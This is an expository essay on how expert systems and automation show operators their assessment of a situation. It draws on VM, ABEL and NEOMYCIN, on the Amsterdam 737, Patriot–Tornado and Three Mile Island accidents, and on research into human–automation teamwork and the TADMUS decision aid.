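VM's summary for one patient covers about four hours and lists four conclusions: a slow heartbeat, stable circulation, hyperventilation (too much breathing) and low blood pressure. Each conclusion has a timeline beside it, with a bar for every ten-minute period in which VM drew that conclusion. A clinician can see how long a problem has lasted and whether two problems began together.

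Two further rows give the goal and the patient's actual stage as strings of letters, with C for controlled ventilation and A for assist. The patient's row changes from V, for volume ventilation, to C near the start and stays there. The goal row starts at C and changes to A about halfway along. The two rows together show that VM had been recommending assist for about two hours while the patient, according to its own record, was still on controlled ventilation. The clinicians may have had a good reason to wait.

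The patient's row is more useful for catching a wrong stage. A nurse at the bedside can see the ventilator's settings without VM's sensors. Comparing the row with those settings takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the rules.

A log from later in a patient's day shows why this matters. At 16:40 VM suggests considering the T-piece. At 18:00 it reports hyperventilation and suggests ways to reduce the breathing. At 18:10 it prints "SYSTEM ASSUMES PATIENT STARTING T-PIECE", and at 18:17 it reports hypoventilation. Without the 18:10 line, a reader would have to guess why the patient went from too much breathing to too little in 17 minutes. The line suggests an obvious possible reason, that the ventilator has stopped helping.

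The word "assumes" is well chosen because it shows that the stage is an inference, which someone can contradict. If the patient is still on the ventilator, anyone who knows this can distrust everything VM prints after 18:10. They can also work out that advice on hyperventilation will be missing, because the rule behind it applies only to patients on the ventilator and VM stops using it once it assumes the patient is on the T-piece.

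VM also makes its advice conditional on facts it cannot measure. Before suggesting the T-piece, it checks that the circulation is stable, the patient is not hypoventilating, the respiration rate is acceptable, and the patient has been in assist mode for more than 30 minutes. It cannot detect whether the patient is awake, so it suggests considering the T-piece if the patient is awake and triggering the ventilator, the electrocardiogram is stable, and the oxygen level in the arterial blood is above 70 on a supply of no more than 40% oxygen.

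Those conditions are also a list of gaps in the situation model. Unlike MYCIN, VM prints them automatically, next to the advice they affect, but it never receives information on whether the conditions hold. Fagan and colleagues concede that this leaves the program with "a more nebulous view of the patient's situation", unless it can later detect that somebody carried out the suggestion.

Fagan, Shortliffe and Buchanan (1980), in *Computer-Based Medical Decision Making*, propose a menu of questions a bedside clinician is likely to have, such as "What is the status of ventilatory therapy?" In their sample answer, use of the T-piece has to wait for stable circulation, which requires an acceptable systolic blood pressure, and the current value is 170. The answer states the rule and the fact blocking it in one sentence but omits the acceptable limit, so a reader cannot tell how far 170 is out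 of range.

VM was a prototype that ran on a computer at Stanford, and research clinicians evaluated its output. The displays show what bedside staff could have checked, but they are not evidence that anyone caught a mistake by using them.

### ABEL's patient-specific model

VM's summary lists a slow heartbeat and low blood pressure one above the other, and leaves the clinician to work out whether one caused the other or something else caused both. Its timelines do not show this either. A stage and a set of expected ranges describe where a patient is in treatment, but do not explain what is wrong.

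ABEL, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an attempt to represent cause and effect in disturbances of the blood's salts and acidity. In the thesis behind the program, *Causal Representation of Patient Illness for Electrolyte and Acid-base Diagnosis*, Patil (1981) criticizes earlier medical programs for recording which findings occur together but not the mechanisms that link them. Those programs represented a patient essentially as a list of possible diseases with a score for each.

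Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz (1981), in *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis*, replace the list with a patient-specific model. Their program, ABEL, builds a network in which each node is a state of the patient, such as low potassium, and the links mostly show what causes what. The network contains both the data and the program's hypotheses about them, and leaves out any disorder not needed to explain the case. ABEL builds it at five levels of detail, from the movement of salts between cells and blood up to the names of diseases, and keeps the levels consistent.

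The worked example is a 40-year-old man who has had diarrhoea for two days. In the test, the program first receives only his laboratory results. His blood is slightly acidic, with a pH of 7.32. His bicarbonate is 15, where 24 to 28 is usual, and his potassium is 3.0, where 4 to 5 is usual.

ABEL first lists the disturbances that could produce these blood values. It finds four combinations and narrows them to two. One is metabolic acidosis, in which the body has lost bicarbonate. The other is a pair of breathing disorders that push the acidity in opposite directions. ABEL builds a separate model for each because they are competing explanations of the same values. It ranks metabolic acidosis first because a single disorder is the simpler explanation.

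In ABEL's model of metabolic acidosis, low bicarbonate makes the blood acidic. The acidity makes the patient breathe faster, which lowers the carbon dioxide and partly corrects the acidity. The acidity also moves potassium out of the cells and into the blood, which should keep the blood potassium up, but the measured value is low. ABEL therefore splits the potassium finding into two components. The acidity accounts for one, which alone would leave the potassium normal. The other is a potassium loss that nothing in the model explains, and the published diagram marks it with an asterisk.

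ABEL next tries diarrhoea as the cause of that loss. Fluid from the lower gut contains 30 to 40 units of potassium per litre, several times as much as blood plasma, so losing a lot of it drains the body's supply. ABEL works out how severe the diarrhoea would have to be to explain the missing potassium, then checks this against the existing model at each level of detail and finds no contradiction. The fluid is also rich in bicarbonate, so the same diarrhoea explains the acidosis. ABEL can print the finished model in English, either as a few lines about diseases or as a dense paragraph about bicarbonate and potassium. Both versions end with the sentence "All findings have been accounted for."

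ABEL's method is most valuable when a known cause explains only part of a finding. Patil and colleagues describe a patient with severely low potassium who has both diarrhoea and vomiting, though the physician knows only about the diarrhoea. Diarrhoea lowers potassium, so a program that only links findings to diseases will treat the low potassium as explained. ABEL also compares amounts, and if the diarrhoea is too mild to account for the whole drop, it records the rest as unaccounted for. A physician who sees this has a reason to ask about other causes, and may learn about the vomiting.

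### Diagnosis as a connected graph

Clancey, who had found that MYCIN's rules omitted the reasons behind them, adapted ABEL's idea for use in teaching and called his version the situation-specific model. In his words, "a diagnosis is not the name of a disease but an argument". The argument must connect the abnormal findings to the processes that caused them. Clancey compares it to a geometry proof, which must account for everything given and have no gaps. He got the comparison around 1985 from a tutoring program that drew geometry proofs as graphs.

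In an example from NEOMYCIN, a patient has had seizures and the diagnosis is half finished. There is some evidence for acute bacterial meningitis and some for raised pressure inside the skull. A ranked list would show these as two candidates with two scores, and the diagnosis would seem to be progressing well. A graph shows them as unconnected, which leaves open whether the meningitis is causing the pressure or something else is causing both. The graph is finished only when a single process at its root leads through the intermediate states to every finding that needs explaining.

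On a graph that links findings to causes, even someone who knows none of the program's rules can easily spot a finding with no link to any cause. Clancey was astounded that hundreds of expert systems were producing diagnoses without checking that the final answer covered all the findings.

The graph was to be added to GUIDON-WATCH, a set of displays that Mark Richer and Clancey had built so that students could watch NEOMYCIN work. The main window showed the program's tree of diseases. Each disease's box blinked as the program evaluated it, numbers showed the program's certainty in each disease, and heavy borders marked the most specific diagnoses still under consideration. Selecting a disease opened a table of evidence, with positive findings in bold and negative ones in grey. Another window showed the current line of reasoning, from the overall task down to the question on the screen.

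A student could see at a glance which diagnoses the program was considering. But each evidence table started from a disease, such as meningitis, and showed what supported it. Someone looking for a finding that no disease explained would have had to open every table and compare them. The causal graph starts from the findings, so it shows unexplained ones directly.

Clancey also planned to have students build the graph themselves by posting hypotheses and linking them to the findings. A student with an unconnected symptom would then know that some piece of medical knowledge was missing, and roughly where.

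### What a model has no words for

A graph can show that a finding is unexplained only if it includes the finding, and it can show a possible cause only if it includes that cause. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, point out that MYCIN covered only two infections and contained no other causes for the findings that users reported. If a physician had consulted it about a patient whose headache and fever came from some other illness, it would have given an answer in terms of those two infections or none at all.

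Some gaps are deliberate. NEOMYCIN does not distinguish between types of viral meningitis, because physicians treat them all the same way, with "a lot of aspirin and orange juice". That is sensible for choosing a treatment, though it would not suit somebody tracing an outbreak. Other gaps come from the form of the model. Kohane, in *Temporal Reasoning in Medical Expert Systems*, observes that the order and timing of events often distinguish one disease from another, so a knowledge base without time leaves out useful evidence. Clancey's graph assumes a single underlying fault, which does not fit a patient with two unrelated illnesses. A program that requires one root will either leave that patient's graph in pieces or join it with a false link. ABEL can combine several causes, as it must, because many patients with salt and acid disturbances have more than one.

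VM has the same kind of limit. The stages in its model are ways of ventilating a patient. Clearing the airway with a suction tube disturbs almost every measurement for 10 to 15 minutes, and a program can allow for this only if it has a category for suctioning. Without one, it can only describe the effects as changes in the patient's heart and lungs. The timeline would look orderly but would give no sign that a nurse had caused the readings.

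Coherence also has limits. ABEL's two models of the man with diarrhoea are both consistent with his laboratory results, but at most one of them is true. Ranking the simpler one first is reasonable, but patients sometimes have two things wrong with them. Even within the preferred model, the blood results show only that he could have lost fluid from the lower gut. ABEL's medical knowledge lists three causes of such a loss: diarrhoea, a fistula (an abnormal opening from the gut) and a colostomy, in which a surgeon has brought the bowel out through the abdomen. A model with a colostomy in place of the diarrhoea could account for the same potassium and bicarbonate results, and would leave no asterisk for a physician to follow up. Choosing between them requires a fact that is not in the blood results, but in this case it is easy to get, because a colostomy is visible to anyone who examines the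 patient.

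## Accidents in which the automation misread the situation

On 25 February 2009, the autothrottle (the computer that sets engine thrust) on a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam got the stage of the flight wrong. It cut the engines to idle, as it does on a normal landing just before the wheels touch, when the aircraft was still 2,000 feet up and more than five nautical miles from the runway. The aircraft crashed in a field, and nine of the 135 people on board died.

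The pilots had working screens, as did the soldiers of a missile battery that shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003, and the control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had plenty of lights and dials in 1979. These displays left out different information. A display can omit what the system treats as true, or show that but omit the grounds for it. It can also show a command that the system has sent, which the operator then mistakes for the state of the equipment.

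### Turkish Airlines 1951: landing at 2,000 feet

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. A 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing radio echoes. The left one supplies the captain's screen and the right one the first officer's. The autothrottle also uses the left one, and switches to the right only if the left altimeter's computer marks its reading as unusable. On this flight the left altimeter read −8 feet, an impossible height because valid readings on the ground run from −2 to −6 feet, but the computer marked the reading as normal. Investigators never found the cause of the false reading.

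The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare" for the last moments of a landing, when the nose comes up and the thrust goes to idle. It starts when four conditions hold:

- The radio height is below 27 feet.
- The flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed.
- The aircraft is not holding a selected altitude, or climbing or descending to one.

The rule is sound for an aircraft that really is below 27 feet. While the 737 stayed at 2,000 feet, the last condition was not met, so the mode did not start. Then the crew selected a steady rate of descent, and all four conditions appeared to be met.

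The autopilot, meanwhile, was using the right altimeter, which read correctly, so it continued the approach while the rest of the automation was landing. It kept the aircraft on the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads to the runway, by raising the nose as the speed fell.

| Local time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 to 10:24:23 | 2,000 | about 170 | The crew selects a descent. The autothrottle enters retard flare. |
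| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft meets the glide path from above. |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew extends the flaps fully. |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed starts to fall below the selected 144 knots. |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The control columns shake to warn of a stall. |

The first officer, who was flying, pushed the thrust levers forward at once. The captain took over, the first officer probably let go, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle within about a second. One of the pilots then switched the autothrottle off, but nobody pushed the levers fully forward until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet above the ground.

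### What the crew could see

The captain's screen showed the −8, and when the mode changed, both pilots' screens showed the word RETARD. That word names what the autothrottle is doing but does not indicate the reason, which is a height reading below 27 feet. Nothing on either screen connected RETARD with the −8.

The false height had been causing trouble for nine minutes by then. A landing gear warning sounded five times, first at about 8,300 feet. When the crew tried to engage the second autopilot, it stayed off because it had stored the false height of −8 feet. The crew saw only that it would not engage. During the approach, the captain's steering bars disappeared from his screen, as they normally do below 50 feet.

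The crew knew that an altimeter was faulty. The captain remarked "radio altimeter" after one of the early warnings, and at 10:24:36 the third pilot, who was in the cockpit as an observer, said that they had a radio altimeter failure. The captain agreed. They did not know which systems were using it. According to the Dutch Safety Board, no manual or course for 737 pilots explained that the autothrottle takes its height from the left altimeter. The documentation suggested that with the right autopilot engaged, the right altimeter was the one in use.

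Unlike the operator in the tank example, who could read the rule but needed to see the estimate, the captain could already see the estimate. He needed a piece of general knowledge to recognize that it was dangerous. A line such as "RETARD: height −8 ft, left altimeter. Right altimeter: 2,000 ft" would have given him both the estimate and that knowledge.

Software can also compare the two heights. From 2006, some new 737s had a version that blocked retard flare if the heights differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it. In the investigators' tests, the comparison did not always prevent the mode from starting wrongly.

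### Mode awareness

Mode awareness is an operator's knowledge of the current mode and of what the automation will do in it. To study it, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, gathered pilots' operational experience with the flight management system, the core of cockpit automation, and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood and kept track of that system. The title of another paper in the collection, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", sums up the problem.

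In the traditional picture of a mode error, a person forgets which mode a device is in and presses the wrong button. Sarter and Woods argue that this idea needs revising as automation increases. On the Amsterdam flight, for example, nobody selected retard flare. The crew asked for a descent, and the autothrottle changed mode because of a condition they had no reason to think about. In an essay in the same collection, Woods observes that badly fitted technology tends to place demands on people when they are already busiest.

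Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, put 12 pilots in a simulator and had an experimenter secretly trigger the wrong descent mode during one approach. The aircraft then sank too fast and went below the glide path. In this small sample, ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent until the aircraft was well off the path.

Boeing's screens briefly show a green box around a new mode, but pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of these changes, according to Boeing research quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). The same research found that some pilots wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the programmed flight plan. A pilot who believes this could read the mode correctly and still be wrong about where the aircraft will level off, because the screen helps more with identifying the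 mode than with knowing which data it is using.

### Why other crews landed safely

The display can't be the whole explanation at Amsterdam, because other pilots handled the problem with the same display. Data from 1,143 of this aircraft's flights contained 148 episodes of false radio height. On each of the two days before the accident, the autothrottle had entered retard flare mode in flight. The crews switched it off and landed safely. They did not record the problem because it had not recurred on the return flight or on the ground.

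The Dutch Safety Board details how the accident flight differed. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway at 5.5 nautical miles, which at 2,000 feet put it above the glide path. The crew needed to lose both height and speed, so they expected idle thrust. Roughly the first 75 of the 100 seconds between leaving 2,000 feet and the stall warning went according to plan. The thrust should then have increased, but it stayed at idle, and people are poor at noticing when an expected change doesn't happen.

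All three pilots were also busy. The captain was instructing the first officer, who was new to the airline's routes. The crew had joined the glide path from above, which made them late with the landing checklist, and they were still reading it out as the airspeed dropped. The observer's job was to catch what the others missed, but the captain had asked him to warn the cabin crew about the landing. The box around the airspeed turned amber and flashed for nine seconds before the stall warning, but nobody reacted.

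Following the airline's own rules might have prevented the accident. The airline required pilots to abandon an approach that was not stable by 1,000 feet in poor visibility, but the crew continued an unstable one. Its manual also told pilots to call out every change of mode, but the voice recorder picked up no such calls, and some of the airline's pilots never made them. The captain had gone years without practising recovery from a stall warning, because the regulations did not require it. Boeing had reviewed two similar events in 2004 and decided that pilots had enough warning to recover in time.

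It seems doubtful that a better display would have made the difference in the last 100 seconds, because a crew that missed the word RETARD and a flashing amber box could easily have missed a small number beside them. A better display might have helped more in the nine minutes before, when the captain already suspected the altimeter and there was time to think. RETARD had not yet appeared, so a note beside it would have come too late, but a display could have listed the autothrottle among the systems relying on the −8 reading.

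### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, three days into the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A US Army battery equipped with Patriot, an air-defence missile system, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its radar screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

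The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. Patriot classified an object as a hostile missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its programmers had based these criteria on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

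With the identification system, called IFF for "identification friend or foe", the battery sends a coded signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies. Coalition aircraft used two relevant types of code, encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1. The battery sent a Mode 4 signal and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment. It could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes.

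A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy, because the aircraft's equipment may be broken or the battery may have asked in only one of the two codes. ABEL kept two models of a patient when two explanations fitted the same blood results, but the Patriot crew got only one symbol. They could see how the system had classified the track and knew that there had been no reply, but they probably could not see most of the grounds for the classification. The inquiry's summary mentions nothing on their screen about which flight criteria the track had met, or what else might meet them.

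A fuller display might have read: "Anti-radiation missile. Descending towards battery. Mode 4: no reply. Mode 1: not asked, codes missing. Profile also fits an aircraft landing at Ali Al Salem." The last two items might have made somebody hesitate. Hesitation alone could have been enough, since the inquiry judged that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A rule trace would also have been correct, but it would have listed only the tests that the track passed.

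The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry considered it likely that with a better picture they would have recognized the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The Patriot crews, however, had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war the crews were fighting. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If one sortie in 10,000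 had looked like a missile, the batteries would have faced about four false missiles as well as the nine real ones.

The US and British investigations emphasized different causes. The US military's account, in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF equipment and states that the crew followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the equipment had failed and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting, but it also listed as factors the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the missing codes, the battery's isolation and the planning of aircraft routes. The British account is more convincing because the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly throughout the campaign, as it had in many exercises, so a system that treated a missing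 reply as a sign of hostility was bound to encounter friendly aircraft that did not reply.

The Tornado's crew had also been misled. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times and found them in the correct positions, but these showed only what the crew had selected, not whether the equipment was working. Certain power failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew had no reason to use the procedure for flying without IFF. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a test signal with a control authority after take-off to check that its IFF replied.

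### The valve light at Three Mile Island

In the early hours of 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as designed, to lower it. When the pressure dropped, the control system signaled the valve to close, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

A light in the control room showed that the close signal had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that they relied on the light and did not heed other indications of the leak. The light's circuit did not depend on the valve's position. In the notation used for the tank, the designers had put the command in place of *ŝ*. The braking controller in the *STPA Handbook* that treats its last command as carried out has the same flaw. VM avoided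 it by keeping the recommended stage and the patient's current stage on separate rows.

According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the plant added the light only after the relief valve had stuck open a year before the accident. The light was meant to keep operators informed about the valve, but it could not detect that the valve was stuck open.

A sensor on the valve or a flow gauge in the pipe beyond it would have exposed the error. A label reading "close signal sent" would have been cheaper. It would have left the operators unsure whether the valve was shut, so they might have looked elsewhere for the answer.

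Besides being wrong about the valve, the operators overrode an emergency system that had correctly started on its own and was pumping water into the reactor. They had learned to watch the water level in the pressurizer, the tank on which the valve sat, and a misleading reading made them fear that the tank was filling up completely. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

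Their training and procedures had prepared them poorly for both decisions. The emergency procedure for a stuck valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the backup valve. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same type of valve had stuck open, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. That event had no serious consequences because they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at only 9 percent power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well damage the core. Neither the company nor the regulator passed clear instructions to other plants.

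That earlier case is the best evidence that knowing the valve's position would have mattered. The obvious response to an open valve is to close the one behind it. The Three Mile Island operators had more than two hours to do so, while the Patriot crew had only a minute to act.

### Choosing what to show without hindsight

A missing piece of information is easy to identify once investigators have found it. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) warns that knowing how an accident ended biases people's judgement of the decisions that led to it. The book treats an operator's mistaken assessment as a symptom, to be explained by looking further into the system. The warning about hindsight also applies to criticism of designers. The flight recorder at Amsterdam stored about 1,100 quantities, and the left altimeter's reading would have been harder to single out from the others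 before the accident.

Showing operators everything does not solve the problem. More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

A designer who doesn't know which accident is coming can still choose what to display by asking what the current action depends on. Retard flare depends on a height below 27 feet, so the display should show the height and its source next to the mode. For the relief valve, it should show whether the valve has moved. The Patriot classification is harder because it depended on a flight profile and several other characteristics, and the crew would have had to read them all in the minute they had to decide whether to fire.

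## Showing the system's assessment during live operations

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, which is too short for the kind of questioning that MYCIN allowed. If typing a question and reading the reply takes 15 seconds, three questions take 45 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 400 knots covers five nautical miles. By then the first answer is out of date, and whoever was typing has not been watching the radar.

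An operator also has to doubt the system before asking it for an explanation. The pilots at Amsterdam expected idle thrust, so they would have had no reason to press a WHY button on the autothrottle until the thrust failed to increase again.

Systems that could converse better with their users would help a little. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* criticizes the expert systems of its day because they could not clarify a misunderstood explanation, elaborate on it or answer a follow-up question. The program it describes records the purpose of each explanation, the plan behind it and any assumptions made in planning it, then uses the user's reaction to shape the next one. A confused user can get a new explanation instead of the same text again. But the exchange still takes time, and the user has to start it by asking a question.

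### Explanation in the operating room

Anaesthetists are just as short of time, but they still explain things to each other. In *Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations*, Johannesen, Cook and Woods studied them during brain surgery to learn what a computer would have to do to be a "team player" in such work. When a patient's blood pressure drops, the anaesthetist has to keep the patient stable while looking for the cause, and a drug that steadies the patient also changes the readings that might reveal the cause.

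The researchers looked at how colleagues kept one another aware of the patient's condition and the progress of the diagnosis. They compared this with an artificial intelligence system that supplies diagnoses and explanations. Progress on the diagnosis is easy to leave off a display, but a doctor who arrives halfway through needs to know what the others have tried. A treatment may have caused a reading that would otherwise look like a new problem.

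*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes an exchange during an operation to clip an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery of the brain. The surgeons had not yet exposed the aneurysm and the anaesthetists had little to do, so the senior anaesthetist left to check on another case. Then the patient's heart rate fell too low. The resident who had stayed quickly noticed, treated it and paged his colleague. The treatment overshot, and the heart began beating too fast.

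The senior anaesthetist came back in, glanced at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning the heart was beating fast. The resident replied, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic", meaning slow.

The senior anaesthetist begins by saying what they have understood from the monitors and inviting an explanation. A fast heart rate could have several causes, including blood loss and too light an anaesthetic. The colleague replies that the heart had been slow, which the monitors no longer showed, so the fast rate is probably an effect of the treatment. The colleague also judges a fast heart to be the lesser problem, which is true in this operation. The two could then work on why the heart had slowed.

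Nobody had to ask "why?" or wait for an answer. A rule trace for the same moment might have listed the heart rate, the threshold for "fast" and the usual causes, all of which the senior anaesthetist already knew.

### Common ground

A stranger would have learned nothing from the resident's reply, but it was enough for the other anaesthetist because the two had common ground. Common ground is what team members know, and know that the others know, about the work at hand. Klein and colleagues, who build on Herbert Clark's study of conversation, include in it the knowledge people bring with them, the events everyone has witnessed, and the current state of the work. Both anaesthetists knew from their training that a fast heart rate was safer than a slow one here, knew about the page, and could see the monitors.

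It matters that each party knows what the other knows. In another of Klein and colleagues' examples, Bob does not know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car. If a third person made the arrangement, Bob may be unsure whether Alice agreed to it. When she takes a lot of side streets, he may decide that she is lost and stop following, although she knows where she is going. How he interprets her driving depends on what he believes about her.

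The Amsterdam pilots were in Bob's position, because idle thrust looked the same whether the autothrottle was slowing the aircraft for the approach or landing it.

Teams also have to maintain common ground, which Klein and colleagues describe as testing and repairing what people take each other to know. They think team members tacitly agree to do this for one another. The senior anaesthetist did it by stating his reading of the monitors aloud, which let the resident correct it. VM's printed assumption about the T-piece gave bedside staff the same chance.

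A team that shares a routine can learn from silence. If a colleague would normally mention falling blood pressure, hearing nothing suggests that the pressure is fine. Operators may interpret a machine's silence the same way, which is reasonable unless the machine has failed without alerting them.

Short remarks also carry a risk. If the patient had started to bleed just after the resident gave the drug, the same joke would have seemed just as natural, and the senior anaesthetist might have stopped looking for another cause. The remark saves time only because both people trust the history behind it, and they still need the monitors as a check.

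### Observability and directability

Around the same time, NASA was building software to detect and diagnose spacecraft faults as they happened. In *Making intelligent systems team players*, Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (1991) evaluated such systems within the agency and recommended how to design them. The companion guide for designers, of the same title, identifies design problems that affect a system's reliability as well as its usability, and makes recommendations where common design practice does not solve them.

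In a related paper, Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery treat the user as one of several agents who share the work. They argue that designers must explicitly identify the activities and information that help these agents coordinate. Designers have to do this early, because a display cannot show information that the software never calculates or stores. Similarly, Swartout's digitalis program could not give reasons that were missing from its software.

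Thronesbery and Malin (1998), in *Field Guide for Designing Human Interaction With Intelligent Systems*, give an imagined example from their work with Space Shuttle flight controllers. A prototype reports how long a motor took to complete a movement. The user objects that he needs to see the timer while the motor is still running. Another member of the design team suggests adding the expected time, and the user asks for two expected times, one for both motors driving and one for a single motor. The revised display shows a running timer beside both expected times, with the alarm limits marked.

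With the running display, a controller who believes that both motors are working can see the timer pass the two-motor mark and suspect that one has failed, well before any alarm. A final time would have been just as accurate, but it would have appeared only after the movement was over. The controller doesn't need to ask the system a question or receive a diagnosis, because the expected time provides much of the explanation. VM could have provided similar help by printing its expected ranges.

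Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce the requirements to two, observability and directability. Observability means users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means users can redirect it fluently when they see a need. Christoffersen and Woods argue that many human-machine teams work adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to make up for automation that has neither property.

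"Relative to the state of the process" is the hard requirement to meet, and the word RETARD on the Amsterdam pilots' screens did not meet it. Directability was also poor, because pushing the thrust levers overrode the automation only briefly, and the crew had to switch it off to redirect it.

Showing the system's assessment is of limited use unless operators can also correct it quickly. An operator who sees a mistake but has to go through two minutes of menus to correct it may be too late. A single-button correction is also of limited use if the operator cannot see the mistake, because they will have no reason to press the button.

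### Why the Navy built a decision aid

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. A year earlier, the commander of USS Stark had judged that an approaching aircraft was not a threat and held fire, and the attack killed members of his crew. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme to both events.

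A display that simply made officers more reluctant to fire would not be enough, because it might have saved the airliner but would not have helped the Stark.

Near a coast, the evidence about an aircraft often fits several explanations. A ship's officers would ideally use about a dozen variables to judge whether it is a threat. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally no threat and one below 10,000 feet may be, but many aircraft fly in between. A low aircraft may slow down to get better targeting information or for some innocent reason. If it ignores radio warnings, the pilot could be attacking, trying to harass the ship, or flying without the equipment to hear the warnings.

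Officers also have to keep all this in their heads for several aircraft at once. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the errors that experienced teams made in simulations with the Navy's existing displays. The teams confused track 7003 with track 7033 (a track is the record of one radar contact), remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their initial view of an aircraft throughout a scenario, regardless of new information.

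Researchers had also analysed how officers assess a situation. In 87% of cases, the officers matched what they saw to something familiar, and in 12% they built a story to explain facts that did not fit. The TADMUS designers made displays to support both methods.

### Evidence for, evidence against and assumptions

The aid served a ship's commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who together decide whether to fire. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe its layout in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. The upper half was for decisions made within seconds or a minute or two. It showed the selected aircraft's height, speed and range, a plot of its recent path, and the reach of its weapons and the ship's. The lower half held more detailed analysis and a list of the most urgent contacts.

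A command display shows what to do without the reasons, which is *g*(*ŝ*) in the notation used for the tank. A status display shows what the system has registered about the situation, which is *ŝ*. An officer who sees only "engage" has to infer a situation that would justify the order.

One panel, the response manager, showed the rule and the estimate together. It drew each planned action, such as issuing a warning, as a bar on a distance scale, from the earliest to the latest point at which the action would be effective. These bars showed the rule, and a pointer marked the estimate of the aircraft's current distance. If the bar for a warning ran from 40 miles to 20 and the pointer stood at 25, an officer could see at a glance that the warning was due and that little time remained to issue it.

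The "basis for assessment" panel was for ambiguous cases. The program had a fixed set of possible conclusions, chiefly threat and non-threat. For each, it tried to account for all the data, including data that pointed the other way, by adding whatever assumptions were necessary. The panel then listed the evidence for and against the conclusion, along with the assumptions.

In a hypothetical case, an aircraft at 9,000 feet is descending inside a civil air corridor towards a ship. It has not answered a radio warning, and the ship has detected no attack radar.

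| | Threat | Non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Low, descending towards the ship; no answer to the warning | In a civil corridor; no attack radar detected |
| Evidence against | In a civil corridor; no attack radar detected | Low, descending towards the ship; no answer to the warning |
| Assumptions | It carries a weapon; its radar is off; it is using the corridor as cover | It is about to land nearby; the pilot did not hear the warning |

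The evidence only switches columns. The assumptions are the only new information, and they are the most useful part because an officer might be able to check each one. Morrison and colleagues give the example of an assumption that an aircraft is armed, which a nearby friendly aircraft could check by flying over to inspect it. On this ship, someone could look up the airline timetable or repeat the warning on another frequency.

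The designers hoped the panel would also counter people's tendency to settle on an early explanation and look only for evidence that supports it. The panel puts contrary evidence next to the conclusion and marks missing information as unknown. The Patriot crew had no similar display to remind them that their battery could request identification in only one of the two codes.

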